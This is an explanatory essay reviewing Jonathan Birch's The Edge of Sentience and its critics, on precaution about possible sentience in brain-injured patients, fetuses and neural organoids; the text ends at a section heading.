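# Jonathan Birch's The Edge of Sentience on disorders of consciousness, fetuses and neural organoids

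## How the book decides when possible sentience calls for precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers how a society should treat beings that might be able to suffer when nobody can show whether they do. He came to the subject partly through policy work. He led the team whose review of more than three hundred studies persuaded the British government to include octopuses, crabs and their relatives in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Birch develops a general framework for such decisions in Parts I and II. In Part III he applies it to people who are unresponsive after brain injury, to fetuses and embryos, and to neural organoids, which are pieces of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. The remaining parts cover other animals and AI.

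The opening case is Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 contracted encephalomyelitis, an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. For about five months she slept and woke but responded to nobody. Her doctors gave her a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe for breathing) and a feeding tube without explaining either to her, because they wrongly presumed she was unconscious. Once she could communicate through a keyboard, she described how frightening it had been, especially the suction through her mouth, and wrote that she "tried to hold my breath to get away from all the pain". She had also wondered why she did not eat.

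Birch concludes that people who treat a sentient being as if it felt nothing tend to do it terrible harm, and are responsible for that harm even if they never intended it, because they were negligent or reckless. People who treat a non-sentient being as sentient may waste money, time and attention that other cases needed, but he thinks these harms are often much less serious and easier to control. He does not base this asymmetry on a general "precautionary principle" like those used in environmental policy, and he doubts that any such general principle is true. Someone could reject precaution about pesticides and still accept it for possible sentience. But advice to "err on the side of caution" settles very little, because a token gesture and a ruinously expensive programme could both satisfy it, so much of the framework is meant to help people choose between precautions.

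### Candidates, priorities and three principles

Birch defines sentience as the capacity for valenced experience, which is experience that feels good or bad to the one who has it, such as pleasure or pain. Sentience in this sense does not require intelligence, reflection or a self that lasts through time, but a creature whose experiences were all neutral would not count as sentient.

No available test settles who is sentient in the disputed cases. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), a summary he wrote for the journal *Animal Sentience*, Birch therefore proposes asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient.

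A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence meets two conditions. It must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Sentience need not be likely, but there must be some positive evidence for it. If being unable to rule sentience out were enough, everything would qualify, given the present state of theory. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. The right response to an investigation priority is to gather evidence urgently rather than guess at what might help.

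Three principles connect these categories to action:

1. We ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity behind it is indefensible, or if the people carrying out a defensible activity take less than proportionate precautions.
2. If a system is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to take decisions that put it at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. Society should reach a decision and not leave the matter open indefinitely.
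3. Informed, democratic and inclusive processes should judge what is proportionate, and should return to the question periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears.

The second principle requires people only to consider precautions, and they may conclude that no available precaution is worth taking. Birch deliberately keeps all three principles minimal so that people with different ethical views can accept them for their own reasons, including a utilitarian, a Jain, a Christian who believes in stewardship of creation, and a Kantian who thinks duties about animals are really duties to oneself. The political philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

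### Cortex or midbrain

Which patients, fetuses or organoids are candidates for sentience depends heavily on an unresolved dispute about the brain. On cortex-centred theories, conscious experience depends on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brainstem is needed to switch it on but contributes nothing to the experience itself. On midbrain-centred theories, structures in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, can produce basic feeling without the cortex. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Birch said the dispute matters because the midbrain often keeps working after injuries that destroy large parts of the cortex, and because it starts working earlier than the cortex in the womb.

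Blindsight is the classic evidence that experience requires the cortex. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet do well above chance when experimenters make them guess about objects there. One man who reported total blindness walked down a long corridor and avoided the obstacles. The visual information typically travels through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure. If the midbrain can guide behaviour this well while the person experiences nothing, it seems insufficient for experience.

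The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks, based on the same data, that blindsight may be conscious vision so degraded that people do not report it as seeing. He cites the best-known patient, GY, who spoke of "a black shadow moving on a black background". Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau reply that GY's remarks concern moving objects, but he also guesses well about static objects of which he reports no awareness at all. Birch thinks the evidence, on balance, supports Michel and Lau, but he considers Phillips's interpretation a serious possibility.

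Work on emotion has reached a similar impasse. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies fear, holds that circuits below the cortex produce freezing, sweating and flight without any feeling, and that conscious fear arises only when the cortex represents that activity again. An experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues is consistent with this view. They showed people happy or angry faces that the participants did not consciously register, then let them pour themselves a drink. Thirsty participants drank 280% more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but rated their own mood no differently. Apparently, an emotional response they did not feel had made them value the drink more. Birch is cautious about this result because the mood change may have been too small for people to notice, and priming studies in general have replicated poorly.

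On the other side, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that three structures encircling the core of the midbrain can generate conscious sensory experience: the periaqueductal grey, the superior colliculus and the substantia nigra. The cortex, on his account, is more like a graphics card than a central processor. It greatly enriches what we experience, but a simpler kind of experience can occur without it. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals, made the parallel case for feelings. He posited seven basic emotional circuits, among them fear, rage and play, with the periaqueductal grey at their root, and he had three main lines of evidence:

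- Electrical stimulation below the cortex readily produces coordinated emotional behaviour in rats. Stimulation of the neocortex, the six-layered cortex found only in mammals, almost never does.
- In cats and monkeys, slight damage to the periaqueductal grey drastically reduced motivation, and substantial damage left the animals unresponsive.
- Rats whose neocortex experimenters had destroyed soon after birth still played in a largely normal way.

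LeDoux can accept all these findings and still say that the stimulated rat shows behaviour and not emotion, that the damaged animal has lost something consciousness needs but that doesn't generate it, and that the playful rat feels nothing. Panksepp's experiments can't rule this out, because they measure what animals do. Human experiments are only slightly better, because they depend on people's reports, and someone who reports seeing or feeling nothing may have had an experience they judged too faint to mention. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he gives no single theory more than a 50% chance of being right.

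### Five realistic possibilities

Birch thinks scientists who cannot agree on a theory can still agree on which theories deserve a hearing when someone has to act. He calls this a meta-consensus, and proposes that it covers five positions, ordered from the least inclusive to the most:

- **R1.** Sentience requires brain mechanisms distinctive to primates, for instance in the granular prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.
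- **R2.** It requires mechanisms distinctive to the mammalian neocortex, so only mammals have it.
- **R3.** In mammals it requires the neocortex, but other structures that do relevantly similar work, such as the pallium in birds, can also support it.
- **R4.** Mechanisms below the cortex, with the midbrain crucial among them, are enough for at least a minimal form, though only in vertebrates.
- **R5.** The same midbrain mechanisms are enough, and so are structures with relevantly similar functions in other animals, such as the central complex of insects.

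The most permissive positions largely determine which systems count as sentience candidates. Because R4 and R5 are realistic possibilities, a system with working midbrain mechanisms is a candidate, even for a decision-maker who personally favours a view that ties sentience to the cortex. R3 and R5 also allow for structures with similar functions, which is why the discussion later includes some laboratory-grown tissue.

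Views outside the range lack the evidence to guide policy. A theory that located feeling wherever neurons are most numerous would place it in the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion. But people born without a cerebellum have trouble with movement and can otherwise develop normally. A theory that required language for feeling would conflict with the reports of patients who lose their speech after a brain injury, recover it, and vividly describe what they experienced in between.

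Brain death is the test case for the lower limit. The heart, lungs and spinal cord may still function for a time after the brain has died, but this is not enough for sentience on any of the five positions. A biopsychist, who holds that all living things are sentient, could object, yet the law allows surgeons to take organs from brain-dead registered donors, and the transplants save a great many lives. Birch observes that when families go to court, the serious argument is over whether doctors have diagnosed brain death correctly, not whether feeling survives it. He appeals to the older idea of moral certainty, which falls short of absolute certainty but is enough to set a view aside when the decision is grave.

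### Citizens' panels and the PARC tests

In Birch's scheme, experts judge whether something is a sentience candidate but do not decide what to do about it. He worries about a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own weighting of harms into what looks like technical advice. His example is March 2020, when British epidemiologists urged the government to close schools, having implicitly weighed harm to children against a shortage of intensive-care beds. Birch objects that no democratic process had examined this weighting, though he does not say it was wrong.

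Birch would give that job to a panel of about 150 citizens chosen by stratified random sampling. They hear evidence together, deliberate in groups of 10 to 25 and vote. The panel can also co-opt people to speak for those who cannot attend, such as relatives of unresponsive patients or people who have recovered. Elected representatives keep the power to make law. The panel puts each option through four tests, which Birch abbreviates to PARC. School closures in a pandemic can illustrate them.

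A measure is *permissible in principle* if it could form part of an ethical response, given human rights law and the panel's shared values. Human rights law lets authorities restrict many rights to protect public health, so closure is probably permissible. Medical experiments on people without their consent clearly would not be.

A precaution is *adequate* if it brings the risk down to an acceptable level or, where nothing can, reduces it as much as any permissible option would. Epidemiologists estimate how far closure would relieve the hospitals and say how confident they are in that estimate. Citizens decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

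A precaution is *reasonably necessary* if it imposes no harms beyond those that adequacy requires. Closing schools fails this test if a lockdown with open schools, which Britain tried in November 2020, would be adequate.

To judge whether a measure is *consistent*, the panel considers whether it fits with how society handles comparable risks and whether it creates a new threat. Sarah Lewis and colleagues argued that closing schools exposed children to lost learning, isolation and abuse on such a scale that precaution favoured keeping them open. In such a case, the panel would look for a measure proportionate to both dangers and, if it found none, decide which was worse. The British government closed schools again in January 2021, as the Alpha variant spread.

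Birch offers a procedure for debate rather than a formula that yields the answer. He accepts that two panels could apply the same tests to the same facts and disagree.

### Objections to the framework

*Animal Sentience* published 21 commentaries on the précis in 2026. The journal's thread lists no reply from Birch, but in the book he anticipates several of the complaints.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, argue that what caution favours depends on which error we most want to avoid. If we most want to avoid causing fish pain, caution favours banning fishing even when the evidence is only suggestive. If we most want to avoid restricting people's liberty without good reason, it favours leaving fishers alone until the evidence is strong. They add that even if one error is "often" worse, the opposite error may often be worse too. Tomasz Żuradzki,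 in *The Varieties of Precaution* (2026), likewise asks for a justification for precaution that varies with the domain, and for a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion that lead to different policies.

In the book, candidate status only opens a debate, in which liberty and the burdens of a precaution count in full. This is a fair answer to the worry about liberty, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on proportionality, which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider underdeveloped. They remark that no ordinary panel would raze London to spare its insects, yet the principles do not explain why. How much this matters depends on the case. Pain relief for Bainbridge and a brief explanation of her feeding tube would have been easy to provide and restricted nobody. A precaution that halts medical research or burdens a pregnant woman needs much more justification than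 the asymmetry alone.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also raise practical objections to the panels. They doubt that 150 people can all be heard, that lay members can master the science, or that a country could keep reconvening panels for every new candidate and finding. They also suspect that whoever draws up the options will control the result. Birch replies to most of these objections by proposing small groups for deliberation, open consultation on the shortlist, and a division of labour in which citizens never have to settle a scientific dispute. He says less about the number of panels. His proposal also leaves a bias towards human interests, since a panel may decline to co-opt anyone to speak for non-humans. He defends this as necessary for public confidence. Organoids have no equivalent of the families who might press an unresponsive patient's case.

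John Adenitire, in *Animal Ethics and the Lowest Common Denominator* (2026), objects to the search for consensus itself, because principles that must satisfy people who deny animals any moral status may protect animals very little. Birch concedes that his principles are thin but says this is unavoidable, which is why the first one contains the words "at minimum".

Farhan Lakhany's *Walking the Tightrope* (2026) raises the most basic objection. Birch counts biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, as reasonable, but his criteria for candidates exclude plants and single-celled organisms by requiring evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant. Admitting all life would make the framework useless as a guide, but by insisting on scientific evidence Birch takes a side in the dispute he meant to stay out of. Birch argues in the book that biopsychists can admit their view is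 speculative for now and accept R1–R5 as a working range. Some will, but those who think brains are the wrong place to look have no reason to. Lakhany therefore seems right that the framework is not neutral about what counts as evidence. It can still be neutral among the theories that brain research supports, and a hospital deciding about organ donation could hardly work with anything looser.

A sceptic can also challenge this boundary. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why midbrain theories are not too speculative for policy if biopsychism is. Birch can point to the stimulation, lesion and decortication experiments, which have no counterpart in the case for sentient bacteria. But those experiments establish that the midbrain organises emotional behaviour, and LeDoux disputes the step from there to feeling. A reader who thinks that step too speculative to count as a realistic possibility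 would exclude R4 and R5, and so lose the main reason for treating a human being with a working midbrain and little working cortex as a sentience candidate.

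## Unresponsive patients and fetuses

Two expert bodies have set the midbrain theories aside in this way. In 1994 a task force from five American neurology and paediatric societies stated that suffering "occurs at a cortical level" and that patients in a persistent vegetative state are "unaware and insensate". In 2010 a working group of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) noted that most pain neuroscientists think pain requires the cortex. Since the cortex lacks the relevant connections before 24 weeks of gestation, the group inferred that fetal pain "is not possible" until then. Birch does not reject the cortical view, but he argues that its popularity cannot show that its rivals are impossible. People who reason as if it does so never ask which precautions might be worth taking. He calls this the anti-precautionary fallacy.

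### Diagnosis at the bedside

Each year two or three people in every 100,000 enter a prolonged disorder of consciousness, a lasting state after brain injury in which they sleep and wake but show little or no voluntary response. Doctors classify these patients by behaviour. A patient in the vegetative state may grimace, groan, smile or pull a limb away from something painful, but all of this seems to be reflex. A patient in the "minimally conscious state minus" shows some voluntary behaviour without language, such as steadily following a moving object with their eyes. A patient in the "minimally conscious state plus" may also obey simple commands or signal yes and no.

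These judgements are hard to make, and Birch puts the rate of misdiagnosis at around 40 per cent. One source of the figure is a 2009 paper, *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, in which Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues examined patients in Belgium with a standard behavioural test, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. Of 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed on a diagnosis of vegetative state, 18 (41 per cent) showed signs of awareness on the scale. In eight of the 18, the only sign was purposeful eye movement.

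Derick Wade, a physician who assesses such patients, thinks the 40 per cent figure "misrepresents the data". People who hear it tend to imagine a fully aware person trapped in an unresponsive body. His review, *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?*, covers five clinical studies in which researchers reclassified 80 of 236 patients, usually as having minimal awareness. He doubts that following an object with the eyes is valid evidence of awareness. Patients also vary from one examination to the next. In a study of 123 patients, five further examinations changed the initial category in 36 per cent of cases. Wade concludes that doctors rarely mistake someone with good awareness for a vegetative patient, and that when they do, the patient usually has brainstem damage that spared the thalamus and cortex.

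Given Wade's review, the 40 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how many people are in Kate Bainbridge's position. The review also strengthens the case against basing important decisions on the categories, since patients move between them so easily. Wade himself wants doctors to base decisions on the patient's best interests instead.

### Tests for covert consciousness

Some patients are aware but cannot show it by moving. Clinicians call this cognitive-motor dissociation, or informally covert consciousness. *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026) recounts how, in 2006, Adrian Owen's group scanned a woman who was still in a vegetative state six months after a traffic accident. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain. A region involved in movement became active when they asked her to imagine playing tennis,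 and regions involved in navigation became active when they asked her to imagine walking through her house. Healthy volunteers produced the same patterns when they followed the instructions, but not when they only heard the keywords. In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), the researchers studied 54 patients, and one who was outwardly unresponsive answered questions correctly by imagining tennis for one answer and the house for the other.

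Few patients in intensive care can safely travel to a scanner, so Jan Claassen and colleagues tested 104 patients in 2019 with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They told each patient to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. A machine-learning program trained on that patient's recordings predicted which command the patient had heard, and its predictions were significantly better than chance for 16 patients (15 per cent). Some of the 104 would be expected to pass by luck, and the researchers estimated that about five of the 16 did. However, Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, notes that patients who passed were far more likely to be functionally independent a year later, which would be odd if the results were mostly noise.

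*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study so far, pooled fMRI and EEG results from six centres. Of 241 patients who obeyed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) followed them in the scanner or on EEG. Just over half of the 60 already had a diagnosis of minimally conscious state minus, and the patients were a convenience sample, many of them long-term survivors with access to a research hospital, so we cannot conclude that a quarter of vegetative patients are covertly conscious. The rate also ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which used different tasks and analyses.

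The rate of false positives depends heavily on the analysis. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published EEG methods on recordings from patients who had received no command, so every positive result was false. Three of the methods gave positive results for between 14 and 23 per cent of the patients. Repeating the test produced more errors; with one method, 14 per cent of patients passed on a single run, but 63 per cent passed at least once in seven. Claassen's method gave false positives in only 6.9 per cent of one group and 3.4 per cent of another. At those rates, between about four and seven of 104 patients would pass by mistake, which fits his team's own estimate, so his finding holds up reasonably well. A family told that a relative has passed should still ask which analysis the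 hospital used and how many times it ran the test.

Families can conclude much less from a failed test than from a passed one. Bodien's team also tested 112 patients who could obey commands at the bedside, and 69 of them failed on fMRI or EEG. To pass, a patient must understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the mental effort for minutes. Hawkins describes a woman who failed one such test, later recovered, and said she had understood the task and tried to do it. Researchers have begun to try less demanding tests. In *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG*, two adolescents with severe brain injuries listened to a story while the researchers looked for brain activity that tracked its meaning. Birch warns that less demanding tests will usually produce more false positives.

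Birch's deeper reason for discounting failures is that all these tests are designed to detect thought, whereas families often want to know whether the patient can suffer. If the midbrain theories are right, a patient who can no longer follow instructions could still be in pain or distress, and no test of command-following would detect it. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues argued in 2007 that this was a realistic possibility for patients in the vegetative state, and they thought it probable. Birch accepts only the possibility, but that is enough for him to count every patient with sleep-wake cycles as a sentience candidate, including those with no sign of covert consciousness.

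### What doctors should do for patients

Birch's first proposal is that if a grimace or groan would count as a sign of pain in a conscious patient, doctors should read it the same way in any patient with a disorder of consciousness and give pain relief. The UK's national guidelines, the Royal College of Physicians' *Prolonged disorders of consciousness following sudden onset brain injury*, come close to this. As Birch quotes them, staff should assume that such signs indicate discomfort "at least until there is clear evidence to the contrary". He would drop the qualification, because nobody knows what would count as clear evidence that a groan is painless.

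Clinicians who share Birch's caution still see drawbacks to medicating for pain. Hawkins, who practises neuropalliative care in Los Angeles and cites Birch with approval, supports presuming that patients are conscious, but says doctors must weigh pain relief against alertness and rehabilitation. Wade wants sedating drugs kept to a minimum because they can make an aware patient look unaware. He writes that most experts have seen a few minimally conscious patients improve considerably once doctors cut unnecessary drugs. A rule that every groan calls for medication could therefore hide the awareness it is meant to protect. Birch's proposal still holds, since leaving probable pain untreated is worse than some loss of alertness, but his "without exceptions or caveats" is too strong for the choice of drug and dose.

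The second proposal extends the assumption to all important clinical decisions. Doctors should treat continuing experience as a realistic possibility when they consider a patient's interests, but not as a reason to expect recovery. The third proposal is for medicine and law to phase out the vegetative and minimally conscious categories and use the broad diagnosis of prolonged disorder of consciousness, together with a profile of what each patient can do. Birch says he began the chapter intending to draw the line between the categories more cautiously, but came to doubt that it was needed. He leaves the categories a possible role in predicting recovery. This may be a large exception, because families and doctors rely heavily on prognosis when they decide whether to continue treatment. A category kept for prognosis could therefore still shape the decisions he wants to remove it from.

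His fourth proposal applies the same thinking to ending life-sustaining treatment, which should depend on the patient's interests and known wishes, not on which side of the line they fall. Many patients breathe unaided and need only a feeding tube. In the UK, if family and doctors agree that such a patient would not want to go on living, the only lawful course is to withdraw treatment, which here means food and water. Death can take two to three weeks. One relative who faced this choice told Celia and Jenny Kitzinger in an interview that "to starve somebody to death seems a particularly cruel thing to do". Some families keep a patient alive despite believing the patient would not have wanted it, because they cannot bear the alternative. Sedation helps, but doctors who raise the dose quickly enough to control distress risk prosecution if it kills the patient.

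Birch's fifth proposal is that the law should allow more humane methods. At minimum, it should guarantee that palliative specialists will not be punished for giving large doses of sedatives or painkillers once a team has decided to withdraw food and water. To answer the worry that the practice would spread, he would restrict the guarantee to confirmed disorders of consciousness and publish data on every such death. But a guarantee covering any dose and any outcome would in effect let doctors end a patient's life, and people who accept withdrawal of treatment may reject that. Birch thinks a citizens' panel would very likely agree with him and that the relatives' testimony makes the case. A panel would also need to hear from people who recovered and from the doctors who would give the doses.

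The sixth proposal depends on the fifth. In the first days after an injury, many patients are on ventilators, and families who know that switching one off brings a quick death feel pressure to decide before what the Kitzingers call the "window of opportunity" closes. In a Canadian study, 70 per cent of deaths in neurological intensive care after brain injury followed a decision to withdraw treatment, and about half of those came within three days. Some of these patients might have recovered well, but nobody can find out once treatment is withdrawn because of a bleak early prognosis. Birch argues that if a humane death were available later, families could wait until the patient's condition had stabilised. If legislators reject the fifth proposal, families will still have a reason to hurry. Even with the wait, many patients would do badly. Hawkins reports that about 60 per cent of patients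 with covert consciousness never regain even partial independence.

### From newborn surgery to fetal pain

Doctors once had similar doubts about babies. In 1985 Jeffrey Lawson, born prematurely, underwent hours of heart surgery with a drug that paralysed him and nothing for pain. He died five weeks later. When his mother, Jill Lawson, questioned the anaesthesiologist, the doctor replied that Jeffrey had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics and that nobody had ever shown her that premature babies feel pain. Lawson learned that operating on premature babies this way was common practice and began a public campaign. Meanwhile K. J. S. Anand, a doctoral student at Oxford, ran a randomised trial of light and deep anaesthesia in newborns. Under light anaesthesia their stress response was three to five times that of adults, which was dangerous in itself.

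Anand and his co-author Hickey admitted that none of their data showed whether newborns consciously experienced anything. The American societies for paediatrics and anaesthesiology nonetheless recommended anaesthesia for newborns in 1987. Birch takes this as a model of good precaution. The case was also unusually easy, because pain relief made surgery safer, which benefited the baby whether or not it felt pain.

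Stuart Derbyshire, a pain researcher, long rejected the idea that a fetus could feel pain. In the 1990s he called "fetal pain" a misnomer and held that conscious experience begins some months after birth, through interaction with other people. He gave similar evidence to the UK parliament in 2007 and sat on the RCOG's working group in 2010. But in 2020 he and John Bockmann, who disagree about abortion, argued that a fetus may have a raw, unreflective experience of pain from as early as 12 weeks. They cited studies suggesting that the cortical areas usually linked to pain are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. They also argued that even if pain needs something like a cortex, the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, might fill that role. Fibres from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, reach the subplate at around 12 weeks.

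Birch's eighth proposal is that human fetuses are sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, at about 12 weeks, though he does not claim that feeling begins then. He argues that the line should follow the earliest estimate based on credible evidence, and should move when that estimate changes.

Birch's own evidence about the midbrain mostly supports dates somewhat later than 12 weeks. The superior colliculus shows its mature layers from about 16 weeks and is nearly complete by 20. By about 18 weeks, a fetus's heart slows in response to a needle, which suggests that the periaqueductal grey is working, though Birch thinks it may function earlier. The case for 12 weeks relies on evidence about the subplate, where the key study was of hearing in ferrets, and on work by Anna Ciaunica and colleagues, who infer a working midbrain from early signs of anticipation in fetal movement.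 A date of 15 to 18 weeks would have firmer support. If the rule is always to take the earliest credible estimate, the result depends heavily on who judges credibility, and one optimistic paper can change the cutoff for everyone.

The RCOG reviewed the evidence again in 2022 and concluded that pain before 28 weeks is unlikely. Fitzgerald, in slides on the review, gives one of its main reasons. Before 33 weeks, premature babies react to a heel lance with the same movements and grimaces as to a light touch. This is evidence against pain, since a baby who found the lance painful might be expected to react differently to it. But the evidence is not conclusive, because an immature nervous system might have only one way of reacting to anything. As a guide to treatment, it would also suggest that babies under 33 weeks don't need pain relief. Yet doctors routinely treat premature babies for pain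 well before that age, and even before 24 weeks, as *The fetal pain paradox* points out.

The 2022 group therefore avoided the old fallacy when it replaced "not possible" with "unlikely". But it then said there was "no basis" for considering pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester. An unlikely harm can still justify a precaution that imposes little burden, so this conclusion needed a further argument about the costs and burdens of pain relief. The group did not cite Derbyshire and Bockmann's article, though Derbyshire was a member. In *Fetal Pain*, Dominsky and Solt (2026) describe the question as contested. They report that fetuses respond physiologically to harmful stimuli from the middle of the second trimester, and that opioids given to the fetus reduce the response.

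Disagreement about sentience matters less in fetal surgery, such as repairing spina bifida in the womb, because there are other reasons to use anaesthesia. From about 18 weeks the fetus has a stress response that can trigger premature labour, and it may move at a delicate moment. Anaesthesia addresses both problems. Yet in a review of published operations that Birch cites, surgeons tried to give the fetus pain relief directly in fewer than half of cases. His ninth proposal is that surgeons should always consider it, that hospitals should publish data on current practice, and that the public should help set the general norms.

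### Whether abortion is a separate question

Birch's seventh proposal is that abortion does not become wrong at the point when a fetus becomes sentient. His first argument is that most people accept the killing of pigs and cows for food, so they do not think sentience alone gives a right to life. Debate has therefore centred on whether a fetus is a person, which requires more than sentience. His second argument comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in 1971 that even a person has no right to use someone else's body without consent. In her example, you wake up connected to a stranger who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Staying would be kind, but she thinks you may disconnect yourself.

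The separation holds up well against the simple argument that fetal pain justifies banning abortion. If a fetus might suffer, pain relief addresses that concern directly, and a ban goes much further than necessary. About 90 per cent of abortions in high-income countries take place before 12 weeks, when Birch does not consider the fetus a sentience candidate.

But Birch also takes a side by asserting in the proposal that abortion depends "primarily" on personhood and bodily autonomy. Someone who thinks any sentient being has a right to life will disagree, and can do so consistently if they also oppose killing animals for food. Sentience can also matter to personhood itself. Mary Ann Warren, whose account of personhood Birch discusses, lists it among five ingredients and holds that a person must have enough of them. On her account, a fetus that became sentient would be closer to being a person,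 but still far from being one.

In politics, people often link the two questions. When the RCOG published its 2010 review, the news story *Abortion report* described it as helping those who wanted to keep the existing law. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, used the 2020 article to warn that fetuses might be suffering during abortions at 13 weeks. Some doctors connect the questions too. In *Obstetricians' views on extending the 12-week abortion limit in Belgium*, those open to a later limit tended to prefer one at or shortly before the point when the fetus could survive outside the womb or feel pain. A University of Otago study, reported by Medical Xpress in *Abortion opposition related to beliefs about fetal pain perception* (2021), found that people opposed to abortion were especially likely to think fetal pain begins early. The study doesn't show which belief comes first, and people may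 well adopt the view of pain that suits their view of abortion. Either way, Birch's separation of the two questions is better understood as advice about how to argue than as a description of actual debates.

In 2010 the RCOG suggested that doctors who were asked whether the fetus would feel pain before 24 weeks should answer with a plain "No". Under Birch's tenth proposal, doctors would be honest about the uncertainty, and pain relief might be appropriate in some cases. He suggests telling patients who ask that there is "a realistic possibility of fetal pain after 12 weeks". He uses "realistic possibility" to cover possibilities that may be quite improbable, but a patient about to have an abortion could easily take it to mean that pain is likely. An honest answer would add that the RCOG's reviewers think pain unlikely at that stage.

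Birch is unsure who should decide whether pain relief becomes standard. On a panel that mirrors the population, half the members would be people who will almost never face the choice, but the public as a whole might not trust a panel made up only of women. He tentatively suggests drawing half the members from women and half from the whole population, which would make the panel about three-quarters women.

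## When a neural organoid might be sentient

Patients and fetuses have bodies, so an observer can watch how they respond to a needle. A neural organoid models only part of a brain and usually has no senses or muscles, so the evidence about whether it could suffer has to come almost entirely from what the tissue contains and how its cells fire.

### Growing brain tissue in place of animals

Researchers grow neural organoids from human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any cell type in the body. To make cortical tissue, they typically block certain chemical signals so that the cells become neural, keep them floating in a rotating dish until they clump into spheres, and feed them growth factors for several weeks. The cells then arrange themselves into layers much like those of an early embryonic brain. *Cerebral Organoids as an Experimental Platform for Human Neurogenomics* describes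 a less guided method, pioneered by Madeline Lancaster and colleagues, that can produce cortex, midbrain and hindbrain tissue within one organoid.

Birch thinks there are strong ethical reasons to do neural organoid research. Rats and mice are poor models of depression, autism and schizophrenia, whereas organoids are made of human cells and so express human genes. Regulators around the world endorse the maxim "replace, reduce, refine", yet the number of animals in laboratories has risen drastically in the fifty years since scientists adopted it. Organoids might replace some of these animals. An overly cautious rule that discouraged organoid research could therefore send scientists back to experiments on whole animals, whose sentience is in much less doubt.

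### Why the organoids of 2023 were not candidates

Birch rejects the common assumption that organoids are too small to feel anything. He counts bees as sentience candidates, and a bee has about a million neurons. Some organoids already have that many, and researchers hope to reach ten million.

He gives more weight to the fact that an organoid is a piece of tissue and not an animal. For many years neuroscientists have kept slices of cortex alive without anyone suggesting that the slices might suffer. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) makes the same comparison more forcefully, pointing out that scientists generally treat tissue surgically removed from human brains as non-conscious, even though it can be much larger than an organoid, with mature structure and perhaps traces of memories.

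Birch's main reason for not treating cortical organoids as sentience candidates is that they lack a brainstem. On midbrain-centred theories, they lack the structures that generate feeling, while on cortex-centred theories they have the right kind of tissue but nothing to activate it. Brain-dead patients are not sentience candidates, however much cortex they still have, and Birch thinks consistency requires the same judgement about these organoids.

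Theories that locate feeling in the cortex give more ground for concern about cortical organoids than theories that locate it in the midbrain. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people who favour midbrain theories worry most about fish and insects, while people who favour cortex-centred theories tend to play those worries down.

Birch also cites the lack of blood flow, which he calls a basic prerequisite for any function in a human brain. This is a weaker reason, because neurons need blood for its oxygen and nutrients, and a laboratory can supply both in other ways. Lancaster's group sliced organoids and grew the slices on a membrane, with liquid food below and air above. The slices stayed healthy for up to five months, and their neurons fired in coordinated bursts. A missing blood supply limits how large and mature an organoid can become, but it doesn't show that a living, active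 one feels nothing.

### Brain waves from a dish

In the experiment that worried Birch most, Trujillo, Gao and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week (*Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids*, 2019). At two months the organoids were silent except for a short burst of firing about every 20 seconds. By six months each burst contained a faster rhythm of two to three waves a second, and after that the timing grew steadily less regular.

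The brain waves of premature babies also alternate between quiet periods and bursts, so the researchers trained a statistical model on recordings from 39 premature babies to estimate a baby's age from such features. They then applied the model unchanged to the organoids. Its estimates were poor for organoids younger than 25 weeks. For older organoids, the estimates rose with true age, which did not happen with flat cultures of human neurons, mouse neurons or cells from fetal brains.

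The model could succeed by relying on a few similarities, even if the activity was otherwise very different. Bursts per hour increased with age in both organoids and babies, but other features changed differently in the two. Electrodes on a baby's scalp also pick up a different signal from electrodes touching tissue. Trujillo and colleagues state that they are not claiming an organoid works like a newborn's cortex. Birch accepts all this but still calls the result "a jolt out of complacency", because it suggests that organoids left to grow will follow part of the brain's normal timetable. The result is evidence about development and has little direct bearing on feeling, since researchers don't agree on which brain waves, if any, indicate experience.

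### Muscle twitches and Pong

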